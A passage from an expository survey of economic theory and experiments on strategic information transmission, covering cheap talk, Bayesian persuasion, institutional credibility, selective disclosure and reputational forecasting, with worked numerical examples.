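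Oddly, adding chance to the conversation can reduce the expected error. When b = 0.1, the best ordinary equilibrium has two ranges split at 0.3, and the expected error is 0.0308. In a scheme of Krishna and Morgan's, the department first says whether its need is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery gives the department a 5/9 chance to add whether the need is also above 0.4. A department that needs slightly less than 0.2 would like to claim more, but if the lottery doesn't let it add the second statement, it gets 0.6, far more than it wants. That risk keeps it honest, and the expected error falls to 0.0300, an improvement of under 3 percent. The two sides can run the lottery themselves by each naming a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment and using the last two digits of the sum, which neither can bias alone. Blume, Board and Kawamura obtain a similar improvement from a channel that sometimes loses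 the message.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in final form in 2006), the economists Cai and Wang tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender either sent the receiver a number or chose a set from which the computer picked one at random to send. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the secret number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a certain amount, the bias, which both could see on their screens. No two students played together twice, roles changed at random, and both players learned the secret number after each round.

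Because the secret numbers were two apart, the theory predicts complete honesty when the bias is 0.5. As the bias grows, the sender should merge more of the numbers, and with a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling. Cai and Wang used correlations to measure how much information got through. The predicted correlations are shown here first and the actual ones second.

| Bias | Numbers the sender should merge | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
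|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 with 3; 5 with 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | all | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Every correlation falls as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more and receivers relied on messages more than in the most informative equilibrium, a pattern that Cai and Wang call overcommunication. This didn't always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, actions tracked the secret number slightly less closely than predicted (last column), because senders and receivers often misjudged each other.

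The case with a bias of 4 has the most data, 580 rounds. Senders said "9" in 332 of them, and in those rounds the secret number averaged 5.96, while receivers chose 6.61 on average. In 44 percent of the rounds where senders said "5", the secret number was 1, since many senders had added their bias to it. Receivers who heard "5" chose 4.29 on average, and the right answer was 3.25.

So the messages were informative, and a receiver who knew these frequencies could have cut the squared error by nearly a fifth. Actual receivers earned 65.8 points per round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by choosing 5 every time without reading the message. Senders earned 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. Over all 580 rounds, the secret number averaged 4.95 and the action 5.59, so senders fooled receivers on average, which can't happen in equilibrium. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication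 of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reports that every version of the experiment produced this kind of bias.

Practice made little difference. In a 31-round session with the bias fixed at 4, receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Cai and Wang also gave senders a signal that was sometimes wrong, to test whether receivers were just deferring to an expert, but overcommunication continued much as before.

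Their preferred explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from honesty. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step up adds the bias, a receiver who expects that subtracts it, and so on. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of such experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out that the second-step sender says "9" whatever the secret number is, and "9" was the most common message. They also describe a study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, who tracked senders' eyes and found that the senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. The cause could be guilt or mental effort.

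Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese students, though behaviour was closer to equilibrium when there were only three possible numbers. A more serious doubt arises because senders in most of these experiments pick their messages from the same list of numbers as the possible states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) raises the possibility that this encourages people to exaggerate and overcommunicate. Laboratory experiments in which strangers send each other single digits may be a poor guide to how far a finance director trusts a department head.

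### An adviser who may know nothing

In the basic model the adviser always knows the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bullshitter, his term for someone who neither knows nor cares what is true, harms the truth more than a liar does. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, tested the claim by adding a chance that the adviser is ignorant and wants the budget to be as high or as low as possible. The receiver knows this chance and which way an ignorant adviser would push, but doesn't know whether the adviser is ignorant.

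The paper concentrates on equilibria with two messages, "low" and "high". An adviser who is certain to know the need switches from "low" to "high" at 0.5 − 2b. With a large bias (b = 0.2), the switch happens at 0.1, so "low" is rare and "high" conveys very little information. If there is a one in ten chance that the adviser is ignorant, the model gives the following results.

| Adviser | Need at which an informed adviser switches to "high" | Receiver's expected squared error |
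|---|---|---|
| Always informed | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| May be ignorant and want a high budget | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| May be ignorant and want a low budget | 0.227 | 0.054 |

An ignorant adviser who wants a high budget always says "high", which makes an already weak message less informative. If the ignorant adviser wants a low budget instead, they always say "low", so the receiver, knowing that "low" may come from someone who knows nothing, grants 0.24 after hearing it instead of 0.05. Informed advisers with needs up to 0.227 are then willing to say "low". The two messages now divide the needs more evenly, and the receiver gains more from this than it loses from the occasional uninformed report.

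Srivastava and colleagues conclude that Frankfurt's claim is too general. But the benefit requires a fairly biased adviser. At b = 0.05, again with two messages, the same chance of an ignorant adviser who wants a low budget raises the expected error from 0.023 to 0.034, because the informed adviser was already conveying a good deal. The receiver must also know which way the ignorant adviser would push, which seems a demanding assumption.

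### Two advisers

A receiver who can't trust one adviser might also ask a second. Suppose both advisers know the department's need, both want a budget 0.05 above it, and they report privately at the same time. If the receiver always believes the lower figure, neither adviser can raise the budget alone, and neither wants to lower it. Neither gains by lying if the other tells the truth, so both can report truthfully, and the receiver then learns the need exactly.

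Agreement between the advisers is not a reliable sign of honesty if they talk beforehand. They can agree to add 0.05 each, and their figures will still match. A receiver who trusts matching figures will then give both advisers what they want.

Advisers who lean in opposite directions by the same amount have no such lie in common, since any change in the budget that one welcomes hurts the other. But splitting the difference when they disagree would reward exaggeration. If the adviser who wants a larger budget exaggerates from 0.40 to 0.45 and the other reports 0.40, the budget rises by 0.025. To deter lies in both directions, the receiver has to respond to disagreement with a budget so bad for both advisers that neither would risk it, such as 1. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders". It can support complete honesty whenever the possible states and actions cover a wide enough range compared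 with the biases.

A receiver who can't commit to a punishment will choose 1 only if it believes that the need is close to 1, even though neither adviser reported a need that high. Equilibrium permits that belief because honest advisers never disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should infer from a disagreement. Battaglini proposed a test that removes this freedom by giving each adviser a tiny chance of honestly misreading the need. Disagreements then do occur, and a receiver who hears 0.45 and 0.40 should infer that one of the two is right. The receiver therefore chooses a value between them, which lets an adviser gain by lying. Battaglini showed that if the biases are large enough, no fully honest equilibrium on a single scale passes the test.

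Even a single adviser can be honest about more when a question has more than one dimension. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and wants to sell either one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that a product is good, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. This requires the seller to be indifferent between the products. If one product paid a slightly higher commission, the seller would probably recommend that one.

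Battaglini showed that the receiver can do better still with two advisers. Suppose the need has two parts, defence and health, and one adviser wants too much for defence while the other wants too much for health. The receiver asks the first adviser only about health and the second only about defence. Each shares the receiver's interest in the part it reports on. Because the answers concern different things, they can't contradict each other, so the receiver never has to interpret a disagreement and the equilibrium passes the test for honest mistakes. Ambrus and Takahashi found a weakness in this equilibrium when the total budget is limited. Some pairs of answers are then impossible, and the adviser who favours defence can understate the need for health to leave more room for defence.

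In experiments that Blume and colleagues describe, receivers usually learned more from two advisers than from one when the problem had two parts. But the result depended on how the experimenters presented the problem. Vespa and Wilson found that advisers told the truth when each shared an interest with the receiver in one of the two quantities as the experimenters had described them. When the shared interest was in a combination of the two, the advisers exaggerated in their own favour, although in theory this should make no difference. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, used a single scale and gave two advisers biases that only they knew. Receivers did well by averaging the two messages, but the advisers exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

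Some of these problems are smaller when advisers are penalized for lying. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studied two opposed advisers who report privately on a yes-or-no decision and are penalized more for bigger lies. In some equilibria the receiver always decides correctly, but only because the receiver believes that an adviser who departs from the expected reports has knowingly harmed itself. Once these equilibria are ruled out, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the receiver is sometimes wrong.

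The order of speaking can fix this. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) compared simple ways of consulting advisers who may discuss their strategies beforehand. Even opposed advisers could collude when consulted privately. The only simple arrangement that led to correct decisions and withstood collusion was to have two opposed advisers speak in public, one after the other. The first report determines how extreme the second must be to overturn it. In equilibrium, the second report would have to be so extreme that a false rebuttal would harm the second adviser more than it could help. The first adviser also tells the truth, because it knows that an honest rebuttal would succeed. The arrangement depends entirely on lying being harmful to the adviser who lies. If it isn't, the receiver learns nothing in cases where both advisers want the wrong decision, whatever order they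 speak in.

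## A prosecutor who chooses how to investigate

A department head who asks for a budget already knows what the department needs and chooses only what to say about it. A prosecutor instead chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order before he knows what they will show, and the law then requires him to report the results. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such a prosecutor can sway a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

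In the example, the judge and the prosecutor both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He commits in advance to an investigation, which is defined by the probability of each result if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent. The judge knows these probabilities, sees the result and decides whether to convict.

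### How the prosecutor gets to 60 percent

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a test that sometimes errs against the innocent. Suppose the test comes back "guilty" with probability x for a guilty defendant and y for an innocent one. The judge's probability of guilt after that result is

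$$\frac{0.3x}{0.3x+0.7y}$$

which is at least 0.5 only if 0.7y ≤ 0.3x. Raising x adds convictions and also leaves room for a larger y, so the prosecutor sets x to 1. The largest y the judge will tolerate is then 3/7, and the test comes back "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, the verdicts are as follows.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
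|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

No other investigation gets more convictions, even if it has more possible results. Before the result arrives, the judge must expect the probability she later assigns to guilt to average 0.3, because if she expected the evidence to raise it on average, she should have raised it already. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only constraint Bayes' rule imposes, so any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3 can result from some investigation. Since each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5 and no belief can be below 0, at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases can end in conviction. The prosecutor reaches that maximum by leaving the judge barely willing to convict after one result and certain of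 innocence after the other.

At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she convicts. This assumption matters little, since a y slightly below 3/7 would make her prefer to convict. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that a sender's best payoff typically doesn't depend on how an indifferent receiver decides.

A graph gives the same answer and works for other problems. The prosecutor's payoff, plotted against the judge's belief, is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. By mixing results, he can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph, and the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. The highest curve that can be reached this way, called the *concave closure*, shows the sender's best payoff at every prior. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps from acquittal to conviction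 at 0.5. If she imposed a fine proportional to the probability she assigned to guilt, and he wanted the fine to be large, no investigation would help him, because her average belief always equals the prior.

### Influence without a false word

The judge isn't mistaken, because she knows that the test comes back "guilty" for three innocent people in seven, and 0.5 is the correct probability of guilt given that result. For the 30 innocent people she convicts, the result raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, which one might call deception. It isn't deception in Sobel's sense, because once the result is in, the prosecutor has no other message available that would leave her closer to the truth. He also knew no more about the defendant than she did when he chose the test.

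Her beliefs even become more accurate on average, with an expected squared error of 0.15 instead of 0.21. But she still gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, the same as with no investigation.

Designing the process that generates reports so that it blurs the facts for one's own benefit still seems to count as manipulation, even when every report is honest. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor could have chosen a perfect test just as easily, but he chose one that blurs the facts where doing so produces convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves write of a sender intent on "manipulating her action for his own benefit".

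Knowing all this doesn't protect the judge, because ignoring the result would leave her with the same 70 correct verdicts in 100. If she could commit to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor would have to choose a test that wrongly incriminates only 1 innocent person in 21, and she would get about 97 verdicts right. But she would have to acquit even when a result put the probability of guilt at 0.6, although convicting would more likely be correct.

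The prosecutor's own commitment is easier to believe. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Similarly, drug companies must register the design of a trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with less commitment can't do better than one with full commitment, so 60 percent is the most the prosecutor can achieve. With no commitment and no checks, the prosecutor would always say "guilty" and the judge would ignore him.

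### When the prosecutor can sometimes overwrite the result

Most real institutions are somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an institution's credibility as a probability χ. With probability χ, the announced investigation decides the report. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver sees the message but not whether it came from the investigation or the sender.

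A prosecutor who can overwrite the report will always write "guilty", provided that the word leads to conviction. If the official test errs for an innocent defendant with probability y, the judge hears "guilty" about an innocent defendant with probability χy + (1 − χ). She will convict only if this is no more than 3/7, so the prosecutor chooses

$$y=1-\frac{4}{7\chi}$$

| Credibility χ | Chance that the official test calls an innocent person guilty | Judge's belief after "guilty" | Conviction rate |
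|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4/7 (about 0.571) | 0 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 (no test is good enough) | 0.46 | 0% |

As credibility falls, the prosecutor orders a stricter official test to offset the false reports he will add himself, and the conviction rate doesn't change. When credibility falls to 4/7, the official test is perfect and can't be made stricter. Below that, the reports he overwrites are enough to label too many innocent people "guilty", so the judge acquits everyone.

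So a small loss of credibility can end all influence, but only at the threshold. The prosecutor loses nothing when credibility falls from 1 to 0.6, but he loses all his influence when it falls from 0.58 to 0.57. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse occurs at some prior and some credibility level unless the sender could get the best possible response in every state just by revealing the truth. They also show that a collapse at full credibility is rare, which suggests that a nearly independent institution is usually safe.

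The credibility needed for a conviction depends on the standard of proof. For a prior μ and a standard q, the threshold is (q − μ)/(q(1 − μ)). With a prior of 0.3, a judge who requires 0.9 will stop convicting once credibility drops below about 0.95. Her demanding standard protects her from a blurred test, but it also makes the court much more sensitive to suspected tampering.

The collapse doesn't improve her verdicts either. She gets 30 in 100 wrong on both sides of the threshold, by convicting innocent people before the collapse and freeing guilty ones after it.

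In other settings, a receiver can gain from a weaker institution. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a head of state who wants a firm to make a large investment (2) rather than a small one (1) or none (0). The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if its probability of "good" is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. A fully credible central bank issues a report that leaves this probability at either 3/4 or 1/4. Investment then averages 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. At a credibility of 2/3, that report would no longer persuade the firm to invest 2. The leader does best by ordering a fully revealing report, which raises the firm's expected profit to 1/3, although investment averages only 4/3. Below 2/3, the leader can do no better than say nothing.

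The firm gains from lower credibility because the credible bank's bad report left the firm's belief at 1/4 when it could have revealed that the economy was certainly bad. When credibility falls, the leader has to release that news to keep the good report believable. The prosecutor's "innocent" result already proves innocence, so lower credibility cannot make him reveal more.

### Evidence gathered in private

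A prosecutor who can't alter a result may still be able to order extra tests in secret and hide the results he dislikes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public investigation and can then run more privately, with the receiver unsure how many. The prosecutor can still get his 60 percent conviction rate in some equilibrium, because a public result of "guilty" secures the conviction and no further evidence could change the judge's mind after "innocent".

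A middle option, such as a lesser charge, would change this. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver's three actions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, and a receiver who thinks the odds are even picks the middle one. The sender then wants to run a decisive test in secret and reveal the result only if it is favourable. A receiver who suspects this counts silence against the sender, and if she is unsure enough about how many tests the sender could run, the sender gets less than the full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If she knows the number, the sender can reassure her by running that many meaningless tests and disclosing them all.

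*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) drops the public investigation too. The sender can't forge results, but everything else is private. He repeats one test as often as he can and shows a single favourable result if he gets one. Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to have time for one test or two. A test that errs for 43 percent of innocent people would now produce too many false "guilty" results, so he uses one that errs for 32 percent. With the repeats, an innocent defendant again faces a 3/7 chance of a "guilty" result, and the conviction rate is again 60 percent. Arieli and Stewart's main result is more favourable to senders than Dai and colleagues', partly because they allow the receiver to disbelieve even conclusive proof if she didn't expect to see it.

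Some senders can shade their findings within limits. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) finds that the receiver should then read each claim as the weakest finding that would have permitted it. Suppose the prosecutor investigates in private and a laboratory will certify only that the evidence puts guilt at 0.4 or more. He might intend to reach 0.5, but a weaker investigation reaching 0.4 would earn the certificate more often. The judge expects this and acquits. If the laboratory certified only evidence of 0.9 or more, she would take the certificate to mean 0.9, and he would win a third of his cases. If it certified only proof of guilt, he would investigate perfectly. In each case the judge is as sceptical as she can be and still learns everything the prosecutor found. Escudé shows more generally that when a sender can prove something favourable enough to improve on the receiver's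 default response, being able to prove more works like having more commitment.

The receiver may also design the test herself. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) reports Perez-Richet and Skreta's result that the best test against a candidate who can falsify at a cost has a pass mark above the real standard, so even qualified candidates must falsify somewhat to pass. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that this "productive falsification" makes decisions more efficient. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who tests a worker on probation, where a bad worker can fake the evidence. The need to deter faking limits how intensively the employer can test. She mostly uses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing.

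### Receivers who distrust the sender

A sender must reveal some true information before a receiver will follow its recommendations, and *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) calculates the minimum amount. The prosecutor, for example, has to clear 40 innocent people to get his 60 convictions.

Distrust can also encourage lying if the receiver applies it mechanically. In Brown and Nadendla's *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (2020), the receiver averages the sender's stated belief with its own, giving the sender's a weight α, instead of using Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot rates one escape route from a mine at 10 and another at 8, while a miner rates them at 4 and 8. With α at 0.5, an honest report leaves the miner at 7 and 8, and the miner takes the route the robot thinks is worse. If the robot claims 13 for the first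 route, the miner takes that one. Brown and Nadendla find that the sender has no reason to mislead under full trust (α = 1) or none (α = 0), but may have one in between. The result for full trust depends on the sender wanting the receiver to get the highest reward, so it doesn't extend to a prosecutor, who would lie to a judge who believed every word.

Real receivers have different thresholds. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in the supplement to *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, report experiments in which a sender commits to how its messages will depend on a hidden colour and earns money if the receiver guesses red. In a simplified version with full commitment, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red more likely than not, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. Only about a third had a threshold within ten percentage points of the correct one,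 and the others included both sceptical and gullible people. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that receivers needed a probability of 3/4 to guess red, senders revealed more. The average belief in red was higher when the colour was red than when it was blue, and this gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42, less than the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

Theory predicts that the sender will have no influence when commitment is 20 percent, well below that experiment's threshold of one half. But every receiver there who departed from Bayes' rule was too easily persuaded, much as in Cai and Wang's experiments. With receivers like these, a sender who loses credibility would probably lose its audience gradually, starting with the sceptics.

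## A source that reports many times

The judge hears one case and has to rely on what she knows about the investigation. A source that reports repeatedly also builds a record. An employer can check how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out, a recommendation system can limit the influence of raters whose past ratings were inaccurate, and a language model can read how often another model has been right. A long record might make a source safe to believe, either because the source wants to protect its reputation or because its lies are eventually discovered. Either safeguard can fail, even when the receiver reasons perfectly.

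### Forecasters who want to look well informed

The wish for a good reputation can itself cause misreporting. The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed this in 2006 as a game of *reputational cheap talk*. The sender is a forecaster who doesn't care what anyone decides and wants only to seem well informed. The forecaster gets a private signal, whose quality neither side knows, and sends a message. The receiver is an evaluator who later sees what happened and uses the message and the outcome to judge how likely it is that the forecaster had good information.

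Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) turned this into a laboratory game in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Each ball has a coloured core inside a coloured shell, and the reporter sees only the shell before announcing a forecast of the core's colour. The ball is equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always match, or an uninformative urn, where half the shells are blue and half are orange whatever the core's colour. The evaluator sees the announcement and the core, then states a probability that the urn was informative. The higher that probability, the more the reporter earns. Both players know that most cores are blue.

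Suppose the evaluator takes every announcement at face value. A match between announcement and core raises the probability of an informative urn from 1/2 to 2/3, and a mismatch lowers it to 0. After seeing the shell, the reporter should then announce whichever core colour seems more likely, even if it differs from the shell's colour. An orange shell is three times as likely with an orange core as with a blue one, but if blue cores are common enough, the core is still more likely to be blue.

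| Share of blue cores | Chance of an orange core, given an orange shell | Expected assessment after saying "orange" | Expected assessment after saying "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The switch comes when 75 percent of cores are blue. Above that, in the only equilibrium, the reporter always says "blue" and the evaluator learns nothing about the core or the reporter. With 80 percent blue cores, an honest "orange" would lower the probability of blue only to 0.57. The loss is larger when two forecasters have independent orange signals about the same fact, because the two signals together would lower the probability to 0.31, but both forecasters would still say "blue".

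Below 75 percent, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "blue". If the evaluator expects "blue" every time, hearing it leaves their belief about the reporter at 1/2, whatever the core turns out to be. When 60 percent of cores are blue, that is better for the reporter than the 0.44 they would get from an honest "orange". Honesty is then the better choice only if the evaluator already thinks the reporter is truthful with a probability above 4/7.

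In the main experiment, 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan played 64 rounds in fixed roles, with new partners each round. Reporters decided before seeing the shell whether to report it honestly or to say "blue" regardless. Once they had experience, they chose honesty 49 percent of the time when 60 percent of cores were blue, and 37 percent of the time when 80 percent were. The difference is in the predicted direction, but misreporting was more common even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. (Cai and Wang's senders, by contrast, told more of the truth than theory predicts.) About 41 percent of reporters mostly misreported in both conditions, 30 percent were mostly honest in both, and only 15 percent switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts.

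Evaluators also made a mistake by judging wrong forecasts too harshly. Given how reporters actually behaved, a "blue" that turned out wrong should have left an evaluator at 40 percent in the first condition and 44 percent in the second. The actual averages were 35 and 30 percent, so evaluators punished a wrong forecast most harshly where it was the weakest evidence about the reporter's information. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators mistook accuracy for honesty. The mistake increased the penalty for a lie that turned out wrong, which weakened the incentive to misreport but didn't remove it. With 80 percent blue cores, a reporter who saw orange could still expect about 10 points more, out of 100, from saying "blue". With 60 percent, honesty was better by only about 2 points.

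When a computer that believed every report replaced the human evaluators, honesty rose to about two thirds in the 60 percent condition. It didn't change in the 80 percent condition, where experts gain by lying to an evaluator that believes them. Experts treated computers that started undecided and learned from experience the same way they treated human evaluators. Meloso and colleagues advise relying on experts more when the outcome is really uncertain, and discounting them when the client already has a good idea of the answer.

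### A record that fits two stories

An evaluator in that game finds out what colour the core was, but a receiver often has to act before the truth is known, with only the source's messages as evidence. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, ask what a perfect reasoner can learn from an endless series of such messages. Their main example is a doctor who repeatedly passes on evidence about a drug and may have a financial interest in selling it.

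Suppose the state is either 1 or 0, and the sender gets a series of private signals that are each right 75 percent of the time. An honest sender passes them on, while a malevolent one, who wants receivers to do the wrong thing, reverses every signal. After a very large number of messages, 75 percent are "1" and 25 percent are "0". Either the state is 1 and the sender is honest, or the state is 0 and the sender is reversing everything. Both cases fit the messages equally well, and more messages won't help receivers tell which is true.

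Write ω for the receiver's initial probability that the state is 1, and λ for its initial probability that the sender is honest. In the limit,

$$P(\text{state }1\mid 75\%\text{ "1"})=\frac{\omega\lambda}{\omega\lambda+(1-\omega)(1-\lambda)}$$

If two receivers both start with ω = 0.5, but one has λ = 0.8 and the other has λ = 0.2, they end at 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. They will disagree permanently, even though they have read the same endless record. Neither has learned anything about the sender, because when the prior on the state is even, the probability that the sender is honest stays at λ. The long record removes the noise in the signals but none of the doubt about the sender. Cheng and Hsiaw show that the outcome is the same as if a sender who knew the state had sent a single message.

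A variant of the trick suits a sender who wants receivers to believe "1" whatever the truth. This sender ignores its signals and says "1" at random 75 percent of the time. Saying "1" every time would give it away, because no honest sender would produce that record. With the same starting beliefs (0.5 that the state is 1 and 0.8 that the sender is honest), a receiver who sees 75 percent "1" ends with a belief of 0.83 that the state is 1. If only 25 percent of the messages are "1", the receiver can be certain that the state is 0, because only an honest sender would produce that record.

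Cruder slanting fails to hide the state. If the dishonest sender passes on every "1" but replaces each "0" with a coin toss, the share of "1" reports settles at 87.5 percent in state 1 and 62.5 percent in state 0, compared with 75 and 25 percent for an honest sender. All four numbers differ, so a receiver who sees enough reports can work out both the state and the type of sender. In general, the receiver can learn the state from a long record unless some type of sender produces the same share in both states, or one type's share in state 1 equals another type's in state 0.

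Both tricks can be equilibrium behaviour, but only when the sender might be honest. If no possible sender wants receivers to act on the truth, receivers ignore all messages. The reversing trick also requires, among other conditions, that at least as many receivers are inclined to trust the sender as to distrust it. Receivers can end up worse off than if they had ignored the messages, but only when their initial estimates are wrong, so this doesn't contradict the guarantee about tamperers.

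Concern for reputation can help here, since a sender who also wants receivers to think well of its motives will report truthfully in more cases. In the crystal-ball game, the same kind of concern caused the problem, presumably because forecasters there wanted a reputation for competence rather than good motives, and agreeing with the expected answer is an easy way to look competent.

### Showing one real result out of two

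A rule against fabrication would stop a source from reversing its signals. Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, show how much room for manipulation such a rule leaves. In their basic model, a source gets two genuine results each period, each positive or negative, and must disclose exactly one. The receiver knows this disclosure rule. One of their examples is a company that sends periodic financial reports to a credit rating agency.

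Let θ be the chance that a result is positive. A source that shows a negative whenever it has one discloses a positive only when both results are positive, which happens with probability θ². A source that shows a positive whenever it has one discloses a negative only when both are negative, so its share of positives is 1 − (1 − θ)². A source can reach any share in between by mixing the two policies.

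| Type of source | Chance that a result is positive | Shares of positive reports it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

With chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the ranges overlap between 0.36 and 0.64. Both types can therefore report positives exactly half the time, forever. When its two results differ, the good type shows the positive one in 7 cases out of 24 and the bad type in 17 out of 24. Every report is real, and the receiver learns nothing. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1 the ranges don't meet, so the receiver will eventually identify the type whatever the source does. Bird and Frug call the condition for overlap "keeping in the dark":

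$$\theta_G^2\le 1-(1-\theta_B)^2$$

Because the two types mirror each other here, the condition holds when each result is right at most about 71 percent of the time. The number of results the source can choose from matters as much as their accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a source that shows one result out of n can reach shares from θⁿ to 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. Even with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the ranges overlap once n reaches seven.

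Meeting the condition only makes hiding possible. A good company would seem to have every reason to show its positive results, so Bird and Frug also study what the two types would choose. The agency accepts the company in any period when the probability it assigns to "good" reaches some threshold. The company knows its type and wants to be accepted as often as possible. If the ranges don't overlap, then in the only equilibrium both types show a positive whenever they can, and the agency learns the truth. If the ranges overlap, there is an equilibrium in which both types do this only until the agency accepts them, and then switch to the uninformative mixture. The agency expects the switch and stops reacting to reports, so neither type can gain by doing anything else. A bad company that has been accepted then keeps its rating permanently.

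Bird and Frug prove that some equilibria of this game sustain a long-run acceptance rate arbitrarily close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, that limit is the prosecutor's 60 percent, which the company approaches without commitment. Other equilibria may be worse for the company, and the theorem excludes priors just below the threshold, from which one positive report could bring acceptance (between 0.43 and 0.5 in the 0.6 and 0.4 example). The equilibria that approach the limit are delicate. A good company must sometimes hold back a positive result so that the agency's belief doesn't overshoot the threshold. It is willing to do so because the agency ignores what it hears during a waiting period after positive reports. It's hard to imagine real companies arriving at such an equilibrium, though the simpler one that freezes a favourable belief seems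 less far-fetched.

The source need not know the truth at the start. In a second example, a politician wants to learn which of two reforms is right, and a bureaucrat who dislikes both reforms sees two results each period and discloses one. At first the bureaucrat can't avoid informing the politician, because a bureaucrat who doesn't know which reform is right can't deliberately choose results that favor the wrong one. But the bureaucrat also learns from the undisclosed results. If each result is right 60 percent of the time, the bureaucrat can disclose at random for seven periods and will then know enough to make every later report uninformative. By then, the politician's probability that either reform is right can't have risen above 0.945, so a politician who requires 95 percent will never act. If each result is right 80 percent of the time, the bureaucrat can't stop the politician from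 learning.

Receivers can also miss evidence in a source's reports. Suppose the source takes three measurements, drops one as unrepresentative and reports the average of the other two. Bird and Frug find a case in which dropping the most telling measurement makes the long-run average of the reports zero in both states, although the frequencies of individual values still differ between the states. A receiver who tracks only the average learns nothing about the state, even though tracking how often each value appears would reveal it.

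### Simulated agents who talk about one another's honesty

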